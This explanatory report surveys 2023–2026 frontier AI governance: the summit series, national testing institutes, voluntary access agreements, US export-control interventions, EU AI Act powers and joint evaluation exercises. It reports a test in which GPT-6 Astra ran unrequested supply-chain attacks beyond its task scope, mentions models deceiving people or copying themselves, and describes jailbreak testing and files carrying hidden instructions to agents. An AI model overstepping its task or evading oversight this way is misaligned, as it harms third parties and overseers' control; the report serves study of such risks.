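# Multilateral forums for frontier AI safety, national institutes and bilateral agreements

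## What the different bodies do and how they came about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a small number of companies make. Since 2023 governments have tried to find out how dangerous these models are and to agree on what to do about it. They have set up national testing institutes, signed agreements with the companies and with each other, and met in forums of very different sizes. Accounts of these efforts usually start with the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

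### Why frontier AI is a problem between states

Very few countries have a company that can build a frontier model. Sixteen companies signed a set of safety commitments in May 2024, and the UK government, in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), described the signatories as the most significant AI companies in the world. Nine are American, and the other seven come from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The list includes only companies that were willing to sign, so it probably underrepresents China, which has just one company on it although the British government ranked it beside the United States as one of the two biggest AI powers.

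The harms can spread beyond those countries. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union singled out two severe risks. A model might give real help to a non-state group that wants chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. A company in California can offer a model to users worldwide, and one of them can use it to attack a target in a third country. That country's government may have no AI company to regulate and no legal right to inspect the model.

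Governments have accepted this point in writing more than once. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

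So few companies build frontier models that strict rules in two or three countries would protect everyone else too, so a global body may not be necessary. But without one, everyone else depends on what those few governments choose to do and has no say in it.

### Four kinds of arrangement

A national institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a government body that tests advanced models and develops ways of testing them. The United States announced its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at Bletchley, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023).

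Such institutes usually have no legal power to make a company share a model, so they rely on company agreements. A company agreement is a deal, usually voluntary, between one company and one government or institute on access, testing or research. In August 2024, for example, the US institute signed separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

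Governments or their institutes can also make bilateral agreements. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to develop tests together.

A multilateral forum is a standing body or regular meeting in which three or more states work on an issue together. The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley is an example.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The international network of national institutes is a multilateral forum, although its members are the institutes themselves. The sixteen companies' pledge of May 2024 is not a company agreement in the sense used here, because many companies made it at once and it did not give any government access to a model.

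### Five functions

What these arrangements do falls under five headings.

Assessing the science means collecting the evidence on what models can do and how serious the risks are, in a form that governments with different interests can all accept. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Testing means running a particular model through trials for dangerous abilities or behaviour, preferably before its release (pre-deployment testing).

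Setting standards means deciding how to run such tests and which results are too dangerous to accept. The limit on acceptable results is often a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which some duty begins, such as notifying other states.

Reporting incidents means telling other companies or governments when something has gone wrong, so that they can look for the same fault.

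Verifying a commitment means that someone other than the party that made it checks whether that party is keeping it, and enforcing it means imposing consequences if the party doesn't.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early paper on what bodies the world might need, divides the work differently, into eight functions that include developing frontier AI jointly, spreading access to it and controlling the inputs to it. The paper matches these functions with four hypothetical institutions, including a commission to build agreement on risks and a governance agency to set standards and monitor compliance. According to the paper, existing institutions performed only a limited number of the eight functions in mid-2023. Incident reporting is not a separate item on the list, but it appeared a year later in the plans for the network of institutes. The UK government said the network's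 members would monitor AI harms and safety incidents and share information about models.

The table gives a simplified picture of who does what at the end of 2026. Individual agreements differ, and several have confidential terms.

| Function | National institutes | Company agreements | State-to-state agreements | Multilateral forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Own research | Joint research in some cases | Joint research | Main role: international reports and panels |
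| Testing models | Main role | Supply the access | Shared methods, some joint tests | Joint exercises among institutes |
| Setting standards | Testing guidance | Little | Alignment of methods | Declarations, voluntary codes |
| Reporting incidents | Where domestic law or an agreement provides for it | Where the terms provide for it | Early stage | Early stage |
| Verifying or enforcing | Can test a company's claims, usually cannot compel | Voluntary | None | None |

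Governments have put substantial money and staff into science and testing, but incident reporting is still largely a promise. In November 2026, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed better reporting at a meeting that the French president convened. However, Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* (2026) that the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

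Binding duties come from domestic or regional law, not from any of the four arrangements. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A government outside the EU benefits from these reports only if the Commission or the company decides to share the information.

### Wide and narrow membership

From here on, "inclusive forum" means one open to all states, or at least to states of every region and political alignment. A group limited to allies or to states with AI companies does not qualify. Diplomats use the word "inclusive" more loosely. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration promised an inclusive global dialogue and an inclusive research network, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) uses the phrase "broad and inclusive discussion"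 for a meeting of 28 countries and the EU. Those countries were a mixed group that included China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but most of the world's countries did not attend.

The bodies vary widely in size and scope, as two gatherings in 2026 show. In July the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to A News's *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

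One argument for wide membership is legitimacy. Frontier AI will affect people in countries without an AI company, and their governments have little reason to honour rules they had no part in writing. Another argument is reach, because a standard that binds ten allies does not constrain a developer in an eleventh country. If that developer publishes its model for anyone to download, the ten cannot recall it. More members would also help testing. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 asked for methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity, which a few English-speaking institutes cannot supply on their own.

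The need for secrecy, however, favors smaller groups. An institute that finds out exactly how a model can help someone make a pathogen would be reckless to send the details to 190 governments. Companies also worry about trade secrets, and they can withdraw from a voluntary agreement if they think their information is leaking. Small groups also reach agreement more easily. When every member must consent to a text, each additional government can insist on removing a sentence.

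Some scholars argue against building one central body. In a 2025 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argued that only networked and distributed cooperation can keep up with the pace of AI (*Network architecture for global AI policy*). They want governments to extend the existing patchwork until it covers every function. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, predicts that AI governance may become what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. It also cites critics of a global AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. They argue that the nuclear agency has itself had trouble with enforcement, and that states do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about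 the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

The trade-off affects the five functions differently. A scientific report can draw on published evidence, so it loses little when a hundred governments take part and gains a good deal in credibility. Testing for weapons-related abilities is the opposite, since it loses much from wide participation and gains little. Incident reporting lies somewhere between, because a warning that a certain kind of failure has occurred can often be shared widely even when the technical details cannot. A single body with one fixed membership would therefore be poorly suited to some of its tasks, whoever its members were.

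### The summits from Bletchley to Geneva

The summit series is the only forum that has tried both kinds of membership. The UK called the first meeting, on 1 and 2 November 2023, to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, and the resulting declaration kept close to that subject. The governments present, including the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for serious and even catastrophic harm, whether through deliberate misuse or loss of control over a model. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country to address them, though they accepted that these policies might differ. They also said that developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The declaration does not oblige signatories to do anything specific by a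 specific date. Its value was that the United States and China both endorsed the same description of the problem.

South Korea and the UK held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and it produced more than any other. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration and a statement of intent that led to the network of national institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement that went further. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government described this in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. China had signed the declaration at Bletchley but did not sign the ministerial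 statement in Seoul.

The sixteen companies made their pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the same summit. Each promised to publish a framework that sets out how it measures the risks of its models and which risks it would regard as intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk below its threshold. One signatory, Zhipu, is Chinese, although the Chinese government stayed out of a separate threshold commitment that week. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and there is no penalty for breaking the pledge. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

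The agenda also began to widen in Seoul, where leaders treated innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety. At the next meeting, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, those two goals came first. France and India co-chaired the meeting, now called the AI Action Summit, with participants from over 100 countries. The first priority in the closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) is access to AI for countries that lack it. The concrete results were a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. The statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories commend Bletchley and Seoul, note the voluntary commitments launched there, and then turn to information integrity and transparency. It does not mention the thresholds that ministers had wanted to discuss by this date. Fifty-eight countries, including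 China, signed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, ThePrint reported.

New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026) reports that many participants had hoped for a way to keep the benefits of AI from being concentrated in a few American and Chinese companies. It judged the week strong on investment but thin on binding commitments. The declaration has seven themes, ranging from skills to energy efficiency. One is "Secure and Trusted AI", but the word "safety" does not appear in the text, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Early counts of the endorsers varied. *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) gave 89 countries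 and the EU, while the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The list includes the United Kingdom, Russia and Iran, as well as the United States and China, which had not both endorsed a summit declaration since Bletchley.

As the signatories rose from 28 countries to 58 and then 90, the summit texts contained less about danger. This is some evidence that wider membership weakens a text. The most specific government text, the ministerial statement on thresholds, came from a group that did not include China, and the text with the most signatories is the least demanding. But the evidence is limited, because the subject changed along with the membership. Britain had called a meeting about frontier risks, whereas France and India wanted to talk about access, investment and development, which matter more to most of the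 states they invited. Governments also changed between the summits, most importantly in Washington in January 2025. Nobody has yet tried to get 90 countries to agree on a text about severe risks.

Switzerland will host the next summit, the fifth, on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the event. The summit's two priorities are prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The second brings safety back into the programme, but it concerns how people use AI, whereas Bletchley dealt with how companies develop it. The Swiss have deliberately left the framework open, and governments, companies and researchers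 will debate its contents at a series of preparatory meetings. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

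## Agreements that give national institutes access to AI models

The summit declarations don't require companies to show unreleased models to anyone. Companies voluntarily give national institutes access to these models, under agreements that neither side can usually enforce in court. Events in 2026 showed that the government of the country where a company is based can also influence this access.

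### How a company agreement works

Britain published short memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, both statements of intent without legal force. The US institute released only a summary of its 2024 agreements with the same two companies. According to the summary, the agreements cover access to new models, joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and feedback from the institute on how the companies could make their models safer.

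Some agreements are mainly about research. The AI Security Institute has announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement lists joint publications and shared access to its models, data and ideas. A company that signs such an agreement promises to work with the institute, but not to submit every new model for testing.

When a company does submit a model, testing tends to start some weeks before the release. The model normally stays on the company's servers, and the testers send it questions and tasks. A finished product has filters that block dangerous requests, and a tester whose request is blocked cannot tell whether the model could have carried it out, so companies sometimes switch the filters off for the institute. When the filters are on, the testers try to get past them. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and a universal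 jailbreak works on a very wide range of forbidden requests.

The company needs the results early so that it can fix faults before releasing the model to the public. The British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

Outsiders learn much less. The company may mention the tests in its own publications, and the institute may report on a single model or publish averages over many. AISI published averages in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak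 rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Such figures show trends across the field but do not identify which companies' models failed. There are good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous finding secret, but it is harder to see why the full text of the US agreements has to be secret too.

AISI has no legal remedy if a company refuses access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would require legislation. A refusal may embarrass the company, but only if others learn of it.

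### The institutes in London and Washington

AISI opened in November 2023 and grew out of a taskforce that the British government had given an initial £100 million. In September 2026 Bloomberg still described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Bloomberg via Business Standard). It has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several other institutes use Inspect, its free software for running tests. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name to reflect a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and since July 2026 the institute has belonged to a new department, the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It remains a research organisation that does not license models and cannot delay a release.

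The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and made it the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested, though access remained voluntary. The new mandate centres on national security, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

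A year later President Trump gave a central part of the work to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. These agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can give the federal government access to such a model 30 days before they release it, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The White House reportedly wanted 90 days at first, but companies lobbied against it.

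Companies remain free to decline. The law firm Alston & Bird stresses in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that Trump expressly disclaimed any authority in the order to require licences, preclearance or permits. But RUSI points out that the US government gets its preview before any other partner, on criteria that outsiders cannot see. If the American review takes the whole month, Britain has no time to conduct its own before the release.

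### A test before release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began to release its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested the model before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites the letter.

On 28 September, the institute reported that Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that the real target relies on) that nobody had asked for, against targets outside the scope of its task. The testers ran the model in a full simulation, without the classifiers that OpenAI uses to detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain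 attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

The comparison suggests that the newer model is more than four times as prone to overstep its instructions as the older one. Neither number is a good estimate of how often the finished product would attack a real company, because the simulation ran without classifiers.

The test did not stop the release. OpenAI offered Astra to a limited set of organisations first, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. It is unclear how much of this caution came from the British test, because OpenAI had already announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the highest cyber risk level in its own safety framework. The British figures became public 25 days after the model's release.

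### The suspension of June 2026

Testing before release did not prevent the US government from directing Anthropic to suspend access. On 9 June 2026 the company released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that restrict what it will discuss in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, went only to trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

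At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a Department of Commerce directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Five senators gave the same account in a letter to the administration, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in August. Reports that Washington suspended foreigners' access are right about the order but understate its effect.

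The department used an export control, a rule that normally keeps sensitive goods and technology from leaving the country. The directive required Anthropic to get US permission before giving any foreign national access, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that ruled out licences and permits.

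The government acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards and told officials about it, as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic answered that the method consisted essentially of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. It said the method had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published evidence to settle the matter. The government had taken part in the tests before the launch, but it acted only after Amazon's tip.

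On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to deal with security risks proactively and had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. This is a kind of company agreement, but Anthropic made it while the government was still blocking its newest products. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. OpenAI did so, but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

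The order affected allies who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Cyber defenders in partner countries also lost access.

The senators objected that nobody could predict what the administration would do next, though they did not dispute that it may have had a real security concern. In their letter, they asked which standards and legal powers the administration relied on, what role CAISI and other agencies played, and how a company could appeal. They also warned that customers would turn to Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the order. This is weak evidence because share prices rise for many reasons,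 but a foreign buyer who has seen a model suddenly become unavailable will probably want a second supplier.

### Britain loses its place in the queue

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access. The *Financial Times* described this as the first time the institute had not received a major model before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic did not explain why it treated them differently.

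A likely explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official justified the request by saying "Because they're American companies" and called it the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

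The official also said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This concern is reasonable, because a model that can find holes in government networks is most dangerous before those holes are patched, and each additional tester adds a risk of leaks. But it only justifies a delay, and it is a weaker reason to withhold the models from AISI than from most other bodies, since Britain and the United States already share some of their most sensitive intelligence.

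The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced this the next day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. By then Mythos 5.1 had been on the market for almost six weeks.

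Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

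### Agreements between states

Britain already had an agreement with the United States when this happened. In a memorandum of April 2024, the two governments agreed to align their scientific methods, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. The memorandum covered cooperation between the institutes and gave AISI no right of access to American companies' models. Stronger terms might not have helped much either, because the US government reversed its export policy twice in three weeks and could also have set aside a memorandum.

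Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership on 13 October 2026, the day after Narayan's announcement. It builds on an agreement of May 2024 between the two countries and recommits their institutes to working together. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes work in three areas:

- On standards, the two governments will develop compatible security standards, so that good practice in one country can gain recognition in the other.
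- On information, they will share more about security problems. Sensitive reports can go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- On technical work, the institutes will regularly compare notes on frontier capabilities, new risks and testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

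The Five Eyes clause is probably the most useful, because those channels already exist and have rules for keeping secrets. Much of the rest is tentative, since the governments promise to "explore" coordinated evaluations and to identify priorities for later, and the announcement sets no dates or budget. A deeper limitation is that the leading developers are American, so two institutes can pool what they know about a model, but neither can get the other access to it.

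### Legal powers in Brussels and an accord in Washington

The European Union instead requires access by law. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the company's usual technical interface or by other means, including access to the source code. The AI Office has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

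RUSI considers the contrast with the American order "the heart of the matter". The EU and the United States both want to examine the models, but the EU does so on a published legal basis, whereas the United States uses a classified threshold. A company in Europe can read the rules and knows the penalty for refusing.

The EU's powers cover only models that a company puts on the European market, and they do not give the AI Office a general right to test a model before its release. A company can also keep its most dangerous model out of Europe. In the spring of 2026 the EU had no access to Mythos, and members of the European Parliament complained that Washington was deciding which models Europeans could see, as The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but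 the company had already replaced that model with Mythos 5.1.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker than the EU's law. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An external auditor might find the same faults as a government institute, but a foreign government would hear about them only if the company or Washington told it.

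Ten days later, Trump's new AI task force told developers that they must report security incidents with their models. This demand is firmer than anything in the accord, but the reports would go to the US government.

### The case for and against voluntary access

Speed is one advantage of voluntary agreements. Britain set up an institute and got access to models without waiting for Parliament to pass a law, while the EU's enforcement powers took effect almost three years after the Bletchley summit. In that time, models went from struggling with basic cyber tasks to completing some at expert level, so a government that waited for legislation would have missed most of the change.

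Companies also seem to show more to a partner than to a regulator. RUSI notes that they are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Parliament Magazine that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" whereas AISI had a proven record. This kind of trust brings technical depth, because engineers who expect help with a fault have a reason to switch off the classifiers and explain how the safeguards work. If they expect a fine, they will talk to their lawyers first. The argument is plausible, but so far it rests more on AISI's reputation than on a fair comparison, since the AI Office has had its full powers for only a few months. A legal duty to give access could also coexist with cooperation, just as most companies answer letters from tax inspectors, who rarely use their powers.

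The most serious objection to these agreements is that AISI depends on others for access. It can lose that access if a company changes its mind or, as events in 2026 showed, if the US government asks the company to withdraw it. British legislation would solve only the first problem. Parliament could require Anthropic to submit its models before selling them in Britain, but it could not make the company defy an American export control. The EU has the same problem. If its rules conflicted with an American order, Anthropic would probably obey its own government and leave the European market until the dispute was over. As long as almost all the leading developers are American, the choice between voluntary and compulsory access therefore matters less for other states than it seems.

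Secrecy is another problem. An institute that depends on its partners' goodwill has a reason not to publish results that embarrass them, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has held back. Even elected representatives can struggle to find out what it does. In a September 2026 letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The dispute was about dates and doesn't prove concealment, but it shows that Parliament was not the institute's top priority. Secrecy can also hurt companies. RUSI warns that without a common standard each company negotiates alone, as Anthropic did in June, with a government that can punish it.

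Most governments have no agreement with any frontier company and no institute that could use one, so they rely on what the British and American governments decide to tell them. RUSI expects many of them to turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Any institute can test such models without permission. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government without an agreement can therefore study roughly the same abilities about half a year late, when people worldwide are already using the stronger models.

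## The network of national institutes

Ten government bodies compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until December 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They cannot pass on any access they have to a company's unreleased model. The Network has published three joint tests and one guide to good practice, none of which determines whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

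### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network began with the statement of intent that leaders signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it there, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The members first met in San Francisco six months later. They were the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

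This list differs slightly from the list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy had signed but did not join, although CSIS had counted them as potential members. Kenya, which had not signed, joined as the only African member and the only one that is not a high-income country.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members' plans in four areas: advancing research on the risks of advanced AI, working towards common ways of testing it, developing shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and bringing in countries "at all levels of development". The paragraph on each area contains the words "we plan" and either "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could do nothing without breaking a commitment. The four areas do not include incident monitoring, which was part of the original plan.

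The mission statement is not a treaty, and it gives the Network no powers over companies or members, no staff or budget of its own, and no procedure for admitting new members. The members announced more than $11 million in funding at the launch, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, but the money was for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, not for running the Network.

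### The pilot: one model, three sets of marks

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions) to see whether their results would match. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the institutes knew two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for a modern model, but used them because they wanted to study the testing process.

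The scores differed even on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Singapore first reported 89.9 per cent, the Americans 96.4 and the British 94.8. The three teams exchanged code and logs and reviewed the model's answers. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules to extract its final answer. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

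On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the three teams' scores still differed after debugging. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining its instructions, and got a score of 82.7. The Singaporean and British teams used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. All three scores are correct, but the American one is closer to the model's best performance, and the British one is closer to what an ordinary user would see. If a safety threshold were set at 80 on such a scale, the model would exceed it only in the American test.

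The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and a poem by T. S. Eliot

The institutes had native speakers for the next exercise, which they presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led a strand on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the prompts on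 two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model marked the answers. People who knew each language then marked the same answers independently.

Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks, but no language fell more than about 15 per cent behind English. On privacy, safeguards were weaker in English than in several other languages.

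The automated marker was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with the human markers in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often when the model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help, and the automated marker accepted the answer because of the warning. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model gave practical tips and advised talking to a lawyer. The automated marker passed the answer, but the human marker failed it.

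Tests of harmful behaviour depend partly on local law, a problem that accurate translation does not solve. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which marked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there.

Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on a benchmark that France had developed for internal use. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this time the members agreed on prompts and software before they started, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards. The members also warned readers not to treat the results as evidence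 that any model was unsafe or fit for release. That caution is justified, since most of the language results come from a single run with few human markers.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents, AI systems that plan their own steps and use tools such as email or a web browser. Britain again led the work on cybersecurity. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with two models acting as agents and two others marking their work. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

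*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of danger. The user might ask for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. A harmless task might lead the agent to a file with hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. Or the request might contain a risk nobody intended, such as when the user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file and one of them includes a password.

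The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These rates are far below those of the language exercise, but not every failure was harmful. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool wrongly, and in English about 30 per cent of the benign tasks went wrong in execution. A low pass rate can therefore reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. A more capable model might score higher because it makes fewer mistakes, or lower because it is able to carry out the fraud.

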